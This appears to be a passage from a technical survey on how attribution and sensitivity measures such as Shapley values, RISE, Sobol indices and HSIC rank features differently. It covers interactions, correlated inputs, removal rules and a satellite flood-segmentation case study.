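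*Kernel Methods for Measuring Independence* (Gretton, Herbrich and colleagues, 2005) proposes two more kernel measures, constrained covariance and kernel mutual information. Constrained covariance uses the largest covariance that functions of the two variables can reach, while HSIC adds up squared covariances over many functions. An on-off switch can vary in only one independent way, so the sum has a single term and the two measures rank patches identically. In the exclusive-or, all of these measures give each patch zero when applied to its switch alone.

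## Why the measures rank features differently on the same model

The three-patch model, 1.2A + C(2B − 1), now has seven sets of scores. All of them come from the same eight outputs, and the measures that need random masks use on-off masks with a keep probability of 1/2:

| Measure | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1.2 | 1 | 0 | A, B, C |
| Banzhaf value | 1.2 | 1 | 0 | A, B, C |
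| RISE score | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.6 | A, B, C |
| First-order Sobol index | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0 | A, B, C |
| HSIC (Gaussian kernel, width 1) | 0.050 | 0.031 | 0.012 | A, B, C |
| Shapley effect | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.15 | B, A, C |
| Total Sobol index | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.29 | B, A, C |

Scores in different rows have different units. Shapley, Banzhaf and RISE scores are amounts of output, the Sobol indices and Shapley effects are shares of variance, and HSIC has a scale that depends on its kernels. The order can be compared, and so can the treatment of C, which gets nothing from three of the measures and 29% of the variance from the total Sobol index. (C's 0.6 from RISE is the mean output, which a patch that the model ignored would also get.)

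### One list of marginal contributions

Most of the table follows from the patches' marginal contributions. Each patch can join four sets of other patches. A adds 1.2 every time, B adds 0, 0, 2 and 2, and C adds −1, −1, 1 and 1. Let c be the marginal contribution of a patch to a random set of the others, with all sets equally likely. Then the measures are:

| Measure | In terms of c |
|---|---|
| Banzhaf value | mean of c |
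| Shapley value | mean of c, reweighted so that each set size counts equally |
| RISE score | mean output + ½ × mean of c |
| First-order Sobol index | (mean of c)² / (4 × variance of the output) |
| Total Sobol index | mean of c² / (4 × variance of the output) |
| HSIC | distance between the distributions of v(S) and v(S) + c |

Shapley, Banzhaf and RISE scores are weighted sums of the model's outputs on masked inputs. Lin and colleagues list the weights for these scores next to those for occlusion, which uses only the outputs for the full image and the image with one patch hidden. Sobol indices involve squares of the outputs, so no fixed set of weights can produce them.

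The two Sobol indices differ only in whether the squaring comes before or after the averaging. For any list of numbers, the mean of the squares equals the square of the mean plus the variance. The gap between a patch's total and first-order index is therefore

variance of c / (4 × variance of the output).

A's contributions never vary, so its gap is zero. B's and C's contributions each have a variance of 1, so both have a gap of 0.25/0.86 = 0.29. Fel and colleagues interpret a large gap as a sign of strong interaction. The formula makes this precise for on-off masks, where the gap measures how much a patch's effect changes from one mask to another.

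HSIC depends not only on a patch's contributions but also on the outputs they are added to, because the output is v(S) with the patch hidden and v(S) + c with it visible. In the exclusive-or, half of a patch's contributions are 1 and half are −1, exactly as for patch C. But the exclusive-or patch has an HSIC of zero, because revealing it only swaps the two possible outputs, whereas revealing C spreads the outputs out.

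### When the rankings must agree

Suppose a model has no interactions, so its output is a constant plus a fixed amount w_i for each visible patch. Every marginal contribution of patch i is then w_i. The Shapley and Banzhaf values are differently weighted averages of these contributions, so both equal w_i. The RISE score is the mean output plus w_i/2, and both Sobol indices equal w_i² divided by the sum of all squared effects. If all effects are positive, these measures rank the patches in the same order.

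Negative effects can change the ranking because Shapley values and RISE scores keep the sign of an effect, while Sobol indices don't. For the model 2A − 3B, the Shapley values are 2 and −3 and the RISE scores are 0.5 and −2, so both rank A first. The Sobol indices are 0.31 and 0.69, so they rank B first. Ranking the Shapley values by absolute value, as many SHAP plots do, makes them agree with the Sobol indices. RISE scores need debiasing first, because the mean output shifts them all.

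HSIC can give a different order even in a model without interactions or negative effects. In the model 2A + 2B + C, a Gaussian kernel of width 1 gives A and B 0.050 each and C 0.015, which matches the order of their effects. With a width of 0.1, A and B get 0.031 each and C gets 0.094. The narrow kernel treats two outputs as similar only if they are equal. Revealing A often produces an output that is also possible with A hidden, because B also adds 2. Only C changes whether the output is odd or even, so no output that occurs with C visible can occur with C hidden.

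Most models have interactions, and the first-order indices show how far a model is from this simple case. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Symmetric approximations of pseudo-Boolean functions with applications to influence indexes*, build on the result that Banzhaf values are the coefficients of the best additive fit to all the masked outputs. The variance of that fit is the sum of (mean of c)²/4 over the patches. Dividing it by the variance of the output gives the sum of the first-order indices, which is therefore the share of the variance that an additive formula can reproduce. For the three patches this share is 71%, so a list of Banzhaf values, and therefore a RISE heatmap made from independent on-off switches, leaves out the other 29%.

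### A product of three patches

Three patches with only one pairwise interaction can't separate the Shapley value from the Banzhaf value. A model with four patches can:

0.3D + ABC.

The product ABC is 1 if A, B and C are all visible and 0 otherwise. A classifier might behave like this if it recognised a bird only when it could see the beak, wing and tail together, and added a little for the branch in patch D. There are 16 masks, with a mean output of 0.275. A, B and C play identical parts, so they share a column:

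| Measure | A, B and C (each) | D | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.333 | 0.300 | A, B, C |
| Banzhaf value | 0.250 | 0.300 | D |
| RISE score | 0.400 | 0.425 | D |
| First-order Sobol index | 0.12 | 0.17 | D |
| HSIC (Gaussian kernel, width 1) | 0.0058 | 0.0086 | D |
| Shapley effect | 0.28 | 0.17 | A, B, C |
| Total Sobol index | 0.47 | 0.17 | A, B, C |

RISE and the first-order Sobol index rank the same feature first, but neither the Shapley value nor the total Sobol index ranks that feature first. Sampling noise doesn't cause these differences, and every measure counts a hidden patch as 0.

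Patch A can join eight sets of other patches. It adds 1 to the two sets that contain both B and C, and nothing to the other six. The Banzhaf value weights all eight equally, so A gets 2/8 = 0.25, which is less than D's 0.3. The Shapley value gives more weight to very small and very large sets. It weights the set of B and C by 1/12 and the set of B, C and D by 1/4, so A gets 1/3 and ranks above D.

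Squaring explains the other change. The first-order index depends on the square of the mean contribution, which is 0.25² = 0.0625 for A and 0.3² = 0.09 for D, so D still ranks above A. The total index depends on the mean of the squared contributions. A's contributions are all 0 or 1, so squaring doesn't change them and their mean stays at 0.25. D's contribution of 0.3 shrinks to 0.09, so A ranks above D. Squaring before averaging therefore favours a patch with rare but large effects over one with small, steady effects.

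The disagreement depends on D's coefficient, which is 0.3 here. The Banzhaf value, RISE and the first-order index rank D first when the coefficient is above 0.25, the Shapley value when it is above 0.33, the Shapley effect when it is above 0.38 and the total index when it is above 0.5. All of these measures rank A, B and C first below 0.25 and D first above 0.5, so their rankings conflict only in between, when the steady effect of D and the joint effect of A, B and C are of similar importance.

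Whether total Sobol indices favour interactions more than Shapley values do depends on how many patches interact. If the product had ten members instead of three, the Shapley value would rank D first when D's coefficient was above 1/10. The threshold for the total index would be only 0.044, because random half-hidden images hardly ever show all the other nine members. With seven or more members, the Shapley value favours the product more than the total index does.

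Changing the keep probability can change the ranking, just as changing the measure can. If each patch is visible with probability p, A's mean contribution is p², the chance that B and C are both visible. RISE and the first-order index rank A first when p is above about 0.55, and the total index does so when p is above 0.3. All three rank D first at p = 0.1 and A first at p = 0.9. A's Shapley value stays at 1/3 because it averages over every p.

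In some models, these weights also stop mattering once scores are averaged over many predictions. A function of on-off features is monotone if each feature either never lowers the output or never raises it. Karczmarz and colleagues prove that if all inputs to such a function are equally likely, every score that averages marginal contributions gives a feature the same mean absolute value across the inputs, whatever weights it uses. This is because all of a feature's contributions for a given input have the same sign, so they don't cancel when averaged.

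The four-patch model is monotone. With all 16 masks as inputs and each hidden switch replaced by a coin toss, the mean absolute score is 0.125 for A and 0.15 for D under both the Shapley and the Banzhaf value. For the full image alone, the two values differ slightly, with A scoring 0.29 under Shapley and 0.28 under Banzhaf. A global chart of mean absolute scores can therefore hide differences between explanations of individual predictions. The three-patch model isn't monotone, because C sometimes raises the output and sometimes lowers it.

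### Pure, partial and full effects

The distinction that Fumagalli and colleagues draw between pure, partial and full effects applies to predictions as well as to variance. Let v be any function that assigns a value to each set of features, such as a masked output or the variance that the set explains. The three effects of feature i are:

- The pure effect is v(i) − v(none), the change when i is added while everything else is hidden. It counts no interactions.
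- The partial effect is the Shapley value.
- The full effect is v(all) − v(all except i), the change when i is removed while everything else is visible. It counts every interaction of i in full.

In terms of the pieces m(S), which add up to v, the pure effect is m(i) alone. The partial effect adds m(S)/|S| for every larger set S that contains i, and the full effect adds the whole of m(S). Occlusion measures the full effect on a prediction. For the three patches, the effects on the prediction are:

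| Patch | Pure | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C | −1 | 0 | 1 |

C can be harmful, neutral or helpful, depending on how much of its interaction with B the score includes. The word "but" in "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" also changes sign, with a negative pure effect and positive partial and full effects. A sentiment model might score "but" alone as negative because reviewers often use it to introduce a complaint.

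To find out where the change of sign came from, Fumagalli and colleagues computed scores for pairs of words. The pairs "bad" with "but" and "but" with "enjoyable" both had strong positive interactions. The scores of other words changed in size but kept their sign. "Enjoyable" had a larger positive score under the partial effect than under the pure effect, and "bad" and "acting" had smaller negative ones. Fumagalli and colleagues suggest that the negative score for "acting", a neutral word, may reveal a bias in the model. All the pure effects depend on a slightly odd starting point, because the model rated the sentence as fairly positive even with every word hidden.

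For variance, the three effects correspond to the first-order Sobol index, the Shapley effect and the total index. This explains much of the four-patch table, where D ranks first when a variance measure excludes interactions, and A, B and C rank first when it includes some or all of them.

The word "pure" can mislead when one measure concerns a prediction and another concerns variance. In the four-patch model, A has no pure effect on the prediction, because revealing A alone leaves the output at 0. Its first-order index is still 0.12, because random masks reveal B and C together a quarter of the time, and revealing A therefore raises the mean output. Patch C in the three-patch model is the reverse case, with a pure effect of −1 on the prediction but a first-order index of zero. The scheme gives reliable comparisons only between scores that use the same v.

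Computing a feature's pure or full effect takes two values of v, whereas computing its exact Shapley value takes all 2^d. It is therefore useful to compute the pure and full effects first as a check for interactions. If the two are equal, the feature may have no interactions, or its interactions may cancel out.

### The size of the gap

In *GRANITE*, which introduces a method for dividing data into regions where explanations agree, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) prove that if two methods use the same removal rule and study the same output, any difference between their pure, partial or full effects is a weighted sum of interactions. Each interaction has a weight of 1 in full minus pure, 1/|S| in partial minus pure, and 1 − 1/|S| in full minus partial, where |S| is the number of features in the interaction. Without interactions, all three effects are equal.

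Their next result connects local explanations with global ones. Take the full effect of a feature on one prediction, subtract the pure effect, square the difference and average it over all inputs. If the features are independent and the removal rule is marginal, then summing these averages over the features gives

Σ (total variance effect − first-order variance effect),

where the variance effects are Sobol indices before division by the output's variance.

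The proof uses the ANOVA components. For feature i, the full effect on a prediction is the sum of all the components that involve i, and the pure effect is its main effect. The difference is therefore the sum of the interaction components that involve i. Since these have means of zero and are uncorrelated, the average square of their sum is the sum of their variances, which is the difference between the total effect and the first-order effect. The argument treats each feature separately, so the equality holds for each feature as well as for the sum over features.

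We can check this with the three patches. The inputs are the eight masks, and hiding a switch means replacing its setting with a coin toss. For patch C in the full image, the full effect is 2.2 minus the average of 2.2 and 1.2, which is 0.5. The pure effect is the mean output with C visible minus the overall mean, or 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The squared gap is therefore 0.25, as it is for the other seven masks. In the variance calculation, C's total effect is 0.25 and its first-order effect is 0, so the difference is also 0.25. Both calculations also give 0.25 for B, and both give 0 for A.

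An investigator can use the theorem to estimate, from two global indices, how much local explanations will typically disagree. The estimate is less informative about any particular prediction, because a feature can have a large gap for a few inputs and none for the rest. The theorem also depends on the marginal rule. If hidden patches count as 0 instead, C's squared gap is 4 when B and C are both visible and zero otherwise, so it averages 1 rather than 0.25. The equality does not extend to Shapley values. The squared gap between C's partial and pure effects averages 0.0625, while the corresponding difference in variance is 0.125. Herbinger and colleagues state that the result is limited to independent features and to the comparison of full with pure effects.

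In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, whether a day was a working day affected the output variance only through interactions. A first-order ranking would therefore give "working day" almost no importance, even though the effect of the hour depends on it. This interaction is plausible because demand peaked at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. The hour, the temperature and the year also had different first-order and total effects, so the two global rankings were inconsistent.

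### Different masks, different scores

The tables above hold the masks fixed, but the published image methods don't use the same ones. Their usual designs differ in at least four ways:

| | RISE | Sobol | HSIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 7 × 7 | 11 × 11 | 7 × 7 |
| Patch values before enlargement | on or off | anything from 0 to 1 | on or off |
| Patch edges | blended and randomly shifted | sharp | sharp |
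| Sampling | independent random draws | quasi-random sequence | Latin hypercube |

The sampling scheme mainly affects noise, which shrinks as the number of masks grows. The other three choices change the quantity the method estimates, so two heatmaps can still differ no matter how many times the model is run.

Dimming can reverse the ranking in the four-patch model, as it did in the three-patch model. Suppose that D's coefficient is 0.4 and that the formula also holds for partly dimmed patches. With on-off masks, the total Sobol index is 0.42 for A and 0.27 for D. With values drawn evenly from 0 to 1, it is 0.27 for A and 0.38 for D. Fel and colleagues prefer continuous values because these let them explore the model's response more finely. But differences between their heatmap and one from RISE can then come from the masks as well as the measures.

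The grid can matter even more. If a coarser grid put A, B and C into a single patch G, the model would become 0.3D + G, which has no interactions, and all seven measures would rank G first. The total index would be 0.92 for G and 0.08 for D. Adding the scores of the separate patches does not give this result. *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions* (2012) studies an index that averages the marginal contribution of a whole group to sets of the remaining features. For A, B and C together it equals 1, whereas their separate Banzhaf values add up to 0.75. A grid that keeps the beak, wing and tail together may therefore produce agreement that disappears when the cells get smaller.

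To compare only the definitions, an investigator can use the same independent on-off masks for every measure, with extra model runs for the total Sobol indices. Novello and colleagues already use on-off masks for HSIC, and Fel and colleagues designed their Sobol method to accept the perturbations that RISE uses. RISE would need masks without its usual blended edges.

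## Correlated features and the choice of what replaces a hidden feature

Two investigators who use the same measure and the same masks can get different scores if they replace hidden features with different values. This choice matters most when features carry overlapping information. In the extreme case, two features are identical, as when a bank's table stores the same fact in two columns. For example, a model might have two features, x1 and x2, that are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. The model outputs x1 and does not use x2.

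Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use this example to compare the marginal and conditional removal rules. The table adds two fixed baselines and explains the prediction for an input where both features equal 1:

| | Baseline 0 | Baseline 1 | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output with both hidden | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output with only x1 visible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
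| Output with only x2 visible | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Output with both visible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of x1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value of x2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The marginal and conditional columns differ only when x2 is visible and x1 is hidden. The marginal rule ignores x2 and averages over both values of x1, while the conditional rule sets x1 to 1, its only possible value given x2. The prediction exceeds the average output by 0.5. The marginal rule attributes all of this to x1, and the conditional rule splits it equally between the two features.

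Other averages of masked outputs behave the same way. The Banzhaf values equal the Shapley values here because there are only two features. With a keep probability of 1/2, the RISE scores are 1 and 0.75 under the marginal rule. The 0.75 is the mean output, which is the score of any feature the model ignores under this rule. Under the conditional rule, both scores are 1.

### What each rule costs

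A fixed baseline takes little compute, since each masked output needs one run of the model, but someone has to choose it. With a baseline of 1, x1 scores zero even though it alone determines the output. The same happens to any feature whose value matches the baseline, because hiding it leaves the input unchanged. A method that uses a black baseline can therefore miss a black object in a photograph.

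Fumagalli and colleagues prove that, for a linear model, replacing hidden features with their average values gives the same masked outputs as the marginal rule. For other models, the two can differ. Suppose x is −1 or 1 with equal probability and the model outputs x². Replacing x with its average, 0, gives an output of 0, but the marginal rule gives the model's average output, which is 1.

The marginal rule takes its replacement values from real data, but it can combine them into impossible inputs. Kumar and colleagues describe a dataset whose third feature is the product of the first two. If a row contains 2, 3 and 6, hiding the third feature might produce 2, 3 and 20. No such row appears in the training data, so the model's output for it may have little to do with what the model learned, but that output still affects the score. Kumar and colleagues also cite Slack and colleagues, who built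 models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave fairly on the unrealistic ones that KernelSHAP generates, so the resulting explanations made the models look fair.

The conditional rule avoids impossible inputs, but an exact calculation needs a separate conditional distribution for each set of visible features. The simplest estimate is the average output over the training rows that match the visible values. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) shows how this estimate can fail with continuous data. If every value in an applicant's row is unique, only that row matches once any one feature is revealed. The first feature in each order then receives the whole difference from the average output, so all features get equal Shapley values regardless of the model.

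They also trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only 3 of the 10 features, but the conditional rule gave nonzero scores to the other 7. Averaging over rows with similar rather than identical values makes the scores less sensitive to noise, but also makes them depend on how similar the rows have to be.

Conditional scores also depend on which features the investigator lists, even ones the model doesn't need. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, A and B, that each average zero and both equal 1 in the case being explained. Each gets a Shapley value of 1/2. Kumar and colleagues give general formulas for the effect of adding C, an exact copy of B, to the data. In this example, A's score rises to 2/3, while B and C get 1/6 each. The prediction is the same, but A now looks four times as important as B, and twice as important as B and C together.

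### Sobol indices for correlated inputs

The duplicate also upsets the global measures. Sobol indices for data, as opposed to masks, use the features' real joint distribution. The output of the duplicate model has a variance of 0.25, and the scores are:

| Measure | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| First-order Sobol index | 1 | 1 |
| Total Sobol index | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley effect | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| HSIC (equality and Gaussian kernels, width 1) | 0.098 | 0.098 |

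If two features always have the same values and either one predicts the output perfectly, both first-order Sobol indices are 1. Both total indices are 0, because once one feature is known, no variance remains for the other to explain. HSIC compares one feature at a time with the output and can't distinguish the two.

For independent inputs, a feature's total index can't be smaller than its first-order index, because it also includes the variances of the feature's interactions. This argument fails for correlated inputs because the ANOVA components can be correlated too. Let v(S) be the variance that the features in S explain. The first-order index is v(i)/Var(f), the share of variance that feature i explains alone. The total index is [v(all) − v(all except i)]/Var(f), the share that i adds when all other features are known. Interactions make the total index larger, but redundancy makes it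 smaller, and the duplicate case has only redundancy.

Owen and Prieur work out the intermediate cases. They keep the model that outputs x1 but let the two inputs be normally distributed with correlation ρ. The Shapley effects are 1 − ρ²/2 and ρ²/2 as shares of the variance. The Sobol indices follow from the same definitions:

| Correlation | First-order (x1, x2) | Total (x1, x2) | Shapley effect (x1, x2) |
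|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 0.5 | 1, 0.25 | 0.75, 0 | 0.875, 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 1, 0.81 | 0.19, 0 | 0.595, 0.405 |
| 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

With two inputs, each Shapley effect is the average of the input's first-order and total Sobol indices, so it lies between them, but with three inputs it can fall outside that range. Suppose a model outputs the exclusive-or of two independent fair coins, A and B, and the data include C, a copy of A. A explains none of the variance by itself and adds nothing once B and C are known, so both of its Sobol indices are zero. But A explains all the variance when it is added right after B and before C. This happens in one of the six orders in which the inputs can be added, so A's Shapley effect is 1/6.

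The advice to fix inputs with small total indices is therefore unsafe when inputs are correlated. In the duplicate model, both total indices are zero, but fixing both inputs would make the output constant. A zero total index means only that the input's information is already available from the other inputs.

The usual estimates can also be wrong. Jansen's formula replaces one input's values with those from a second list, which for the duplicate model creates impossible rows where x1 is 0 and x2 is 1. It then gives x1 a total index of 1, when the definition gives 0. Owen and Prieur give a similar example in which one feature records whether a sea turtle is carrying eggs and another records whether it is male. Holding "carrying eggs" fixed while drawing a new sex would sometimes produce a male turtle with eggs.

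### Dividing the variance of dependent inputs

*Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2022) notes that when inputs are correlated, there is no longer a single way to split a function into components. Statisticians have tried to fix this by adding conditions that single out one decomposition. One version, which Owen and Prieur trace to Stone, Hooker and Chastaing, requires the component for each set of inputs to be uncorrelated with the components for its smaller subsets.

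This version exists only if the inputs' distribution has no holes, such as the missing male turtles with eggs, and it isn't available even for normally distributed inputs with a nonzero correlation. Covariances can also make an input's importance negative. Suppose the output is x1 + x2, where the inputs have variances 1 and 9 and a covariance of −1.5. The output's variance is 7. If each input gets its own variance plus the covariance, the shares are −0.5 and 7.5. An unused input would get 0 and so rank above x1, which the model uses.

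Shapley effects can't be negative, because learning another feature's value never reduces the variance explained. For the sum of x1 and x2, they are 0.5 and 6.5 if the inputs are normally distributed. They also remain defined when some combinations of input values never occur. Iooss (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, recommends them for dependent inputs because they divide the joint effects of correlation and interaction among the inputs. To reduce computing time for slow computer models, he estimates them from a faster statistical approximation of the model.

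Owen and Prieur prove that two features that determine each other always get the same Shapley effect. In their extreme example, a model outputs 1,000,000x1 + x2, where x1 is itself 1,000,000 times x2. The first term produces nearly all of the output, yet the two features get equal scores. They consider this reasonable because the output can be written as a function of either feature alone. That holds as long as the features keep this relationship, but an engineer who could change them separately would find x1 far more influential.

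Correlation can make scores less equal. When the output is an exponential function of two correlated inputs, the more important input's share generally rises at first as the correlation grows, then falls quickly to one half as the correlation approaches 1.

A feature that the model never uses can still have a positive Shapley effect, as x2 does. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues, 2022) replaces Shapley's equal split of joint amounts with "proportional values", which split them in proportion to the inputs' separate amounts. With two inputs, dividing the variance in the ratio of their total indices gives everything to x1 and nothing to x2 at any correlation below 1. At a correlation of exactly 1, both total indices are zero, so the ratio is undefined. A rule that treats exact copies alike must then give each input half, so x1's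 share would suddenly drop from 100% to 50%.

### The case for the marginal rule

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional rule but used the marginal rule in KernelSHAP as an approximation. Other researchers, including Aas, Jullum and Løland, then developed better estimates of the conditional expectations. Janzing and colleagues argue that trying to estimate the conditional expectations was a mistake because the marginal rule gives the right quantity.

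Their argument treats the model's inputs as causes of its output. The number in the salary field is distinct from the applicant's actual salary, even though the two normally agree, because someone could change that number and leave the other fields alone. To find the effect of setting some fields, they use the do-operator of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which describes what happens when someone forces a variable to take a value. The remaining fields keep their usual joint distribution, because typing in a salary doesn't change anyone's credit score. The expected output therefore equals the marginal rule's E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

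This argument assumes only that the program computes its output from its inputs, so it doesn't require a theory of how salaries and credit scores influence each other in the world. By contrast, when x2 is the only visible feature in the duplicate model, the conditional rule changes the distribution of x1 and gives x2 credit for what x1 does.

Strictly, such credit doesn't break the null player axiom, because the axiom concerns the table of masked outputs, and x2 changes that table under the conditional rule. But Sundararajan and Najmi also point out that users care whether a feature affects the model itself. They argue that someone checking a model for fairness might see a large score for a protected characteristic that the model doesn't use, and wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

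*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* lists several versions of the Shapley value that have all been justified by the same uniqueness theorem but give different results. It proposes a version that uses a fixed baseline, with a uniqueness theorem whose axioms apply to the model. This removes the ambiguity only after someone has chosen the baseline.

Janzing and colleagues also tested the two rules on linear models, defining a feature's true contribution as its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. In one experiment, they drew four features at random from a dataset of smartphone movement recordings, trained a linear model to predict one from the other three, and compared the scores with the true contributions. They repeated this 1,000 times and found larger errors under the conditional rule. However, their formula for the true contribution is the marginal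 Shapley value of a linear model, so the experiment measures how far conditional scores depart from marginal ones and can't settle which rule people should prefer.

### The case for the conditional rule

Defenders of the conditional rule object that the marginal rule runs the model on combinations of feature values that never occur. According to Sarpong and Commey, Aas, Jullum and Løland argue that this can give highly correlated features implausibly large scores. The marginal rule's scores correctly reflect how the model behaves on these combinations, but a bank that will never receive such applications may have no interest in that behaviour.

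One version of the duplicate model outputs x1 and another outputs x2. Their outputs match on every row that can occur, so the conditional rule gives them identical explanations. The marginal rule gives all the credit to x1 in the first version and to x2 in the second. An explanation meant to describe the program should show this difference, which the conditional rule misses. But the difference never changes an applicant's output, so it is irrelevant if the explanation is meant to describe how outputs relate to facts about applicants.

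Indirect credit can also be useful. Kumar and colleagues connect the conditional rule with work by Adler and colleagues, who hold that a feature's influence includes what other features reveal about it. If a lender removed race from its data but kept postcodes that predict it, the marginal rule would give race a score of zero. Kumar and colleagues still call the choice between the rules a "catch-22", because the conditional rule needs extra modelling and the marginal rule needs unrealistic inputs.

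### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (*True to the Model or True to the Data?*, 2020) argue that both rules are sound ways to answer different questions. They begin with linear models. For the model x1 + 2x2 + 3x3, if every feature has mean 0, variance 1 and a value of 1 in the case being explained, the marginal Shapley values are 1, 2 and 3. If the features are also normally distributed, and x2 and x3 have a correlation of ρ but are independent of x1, the conditional values for x2 and x3 are 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2, which both equal 2.5 when ρ is 1.

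To show the effect in real data, Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health records from 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. The conditional rule still gave body mass index a score, and the scores of the other features fell. The researchers suggest that such scores could reveal a model's hidden dependence on a sensitive feature, but add that simpler correlation checks can too.

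They then compared the rules on two tasks. The first used loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, and a model that predicted default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their averages. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This is expected, since in a linear model the marginal score measures how much the output changes when a feature moves to its average. The test also assumes that applicants can change one feature without changing the rest, but someone who raises her income may also change her debt ratio.

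The second task was to find the genes behind a drug response. Chen and colleagues took real gene measurements from patients with leukaemia, chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random, and simulated a response equal to the sum of those 40 plus noise. They fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. A dropped gene gets no credit under the marginal rule, even if it is one of the 40. The conditional rule shares credit across the group, and its ranking recovered more of the 40.

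But changing the model also helped. The marginal rule recovered more true genes with an elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated features, than with the Lasso. A researcher who wants to learn about genes can therefore choose a model that represents the correlations and still explain it with the marginal rule. This approach is also easier to check because the model's coefficients are visible, whereas the conditional rule depends on a separate estimate of how 1,000 genes vary together.

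The distinction has not ended the dispute. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the debate as ongoing, and in 2026 Sarpong and Commey still presented the two sides as opposed. Part of the remaining disagreement is about real-world causes, which neither rule represents.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third option. It uses the do-operator as Janzing and colleagues do, but applies it to the real features instead of the program's input fields. Suppose x2 causes x1 in the duplicate model. Setting x2 to 1 then also sets x1 to 1, so each feature gets 0.25, as under the conditional rule. If x1 causes x2, or if something else causes both, setting x2 has no effect on x1, and x1 gets the full 0.5.

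Kumar and colleagues describe another causal method, from Frye and colleagues, which averages only over feature orders that place causes before their effects. If x2 causes x1, this method gives the full 0.5 to x2, which the model doesn't use. So two methods can give different scores even when they assume the same causal structure. Both also need causal knowledge that most datasets don't supply.

### Why image methods seem to escape

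The variance decomposition still holds for image masks, because the investigator sets the switches independently. But the correlation between patches comes back through the removal rule. Suppose x1 and x2 are two patches that always match, the model reads only the first, and each is visible with probability 1/2. These are the Sobol indices of the switches:

| Removal rule | First-order (x1, x2) | Total (x1, x2) |
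|---|---|---|
| Baseline 0 or marginal | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Conditional | 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3, 2/3 |

Under the conditional rule, the output falls to 0.5 only when both patches are hidden, because either visible patch reveals the other. The redundancy between the patches now appears as an interaction between their switches, and the first-order index is again no larger than the total index. The other measures follow the same pattern. HSIC, for example, gives the second switch zero under the first two rules and gives both switches the same positive score under the conditional rule.

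For photographs, a conditional rule fills a hidden patch with content that fits its surroundings, which requires a second model to generate that content. Most image methods use a plain colour instead. *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) warns that masking can introduce sharp artefacts and push an image outside the range of normal data, where the model being explained may produce arbitrary outputs. A high score can then reflect that model's reaction to the colour as well as the loss of the patch.

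### Five ways to hide part of a flood

*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, by Anastasia Schlegel and Ronny Hänsch of the German Aerospace Center, measures how much the choice of replacement matters. They trained a neural network to label each pixel of a satellite radar image as water or background. The dataset had about 450 hand-labelled images of 512 by 512 pixels from eleven floods.

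To score a patch, they replaced it and recorded the average fall in the predicted probability of water across the rest of the area that the network had labelled as water. A positive score means that the original patch supported the prediction. They hid one patch at a time, so the scores are closer to occlusion than to RISE or Shapley values, but those methods face the same choice of replacement. With overlapping patches of 32 by 32 pixels, five replacements gave these results:

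| Replacement | Closest removal rule | Typical heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest value in the image | Fixed baseline | Mostly positive, highest over background |
| Average background value | Fixed baseline | Sign of water and background varies with the scene |
| Random constant based on nearby pixels | Rough conditional rule | Like the average background, but patchier |
| Patch from another image | Marginal rule | Like the average background, but smoother |
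| The same pixels, shuffled | None of the three | Highest along the water's edge |

Replacing a hidden feature with the lowest value shows the danger of an arbitrary baseline. Calm water reflects little radar back to the satellite and appears dark, so the network classifies a very dark patch on dry land as water. The background then gets a high score because the replacement adds a false flood. A black patch is a common choice for photographs, but here it resembles one of the two classes.

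Three of the replacements gave similar maps, although they correspond to different removal rules. Schlegel and Hänsch attribute this to the data. Most pixels are background, so a random patch from another image or a value drawn from nearby usually looks like background too. The agreement might disappear in a dataset with more water.

Shuffling can reverse the sign of the scores. In one group of images with wide rivers and high water coverage, replacing patches with the average background value gave water positive scores and the background negative ones. Shuffling the pixels instead reversed both signs. The network and the images were the same, so two readers who each saw a different heatmap would reach opposite conclusions about what supported the prediction.

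Schlegel and Hänsch also report that the signs differ between groups of images under the average-background replacement. This is weaker evidence than the reversal between replacements within one group, because they formed the groups partly from the scores in those heatmaps, including the mean score of water. The groups' scores were therefore bound to differ somewhat.

They then removed patches from 44 test images, highest-ranked first, and tracked the Dice score, which measures the overlap between predicted and actual water from 0 to 1. With the lowest-value heatmaps, the Dice score stayed near 0.8 at first and fell sharply only towards the end, so the highest-ranked patches were not the ones that mattered most to the prediction. With the average-background heatmaps, it fell to about 0.3 after the first 30% of removals in the group with wide rivers, but declined slowly in three of the other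 four groups. Shuffling did well on images with narrow or scattered water and poorly on the rest.

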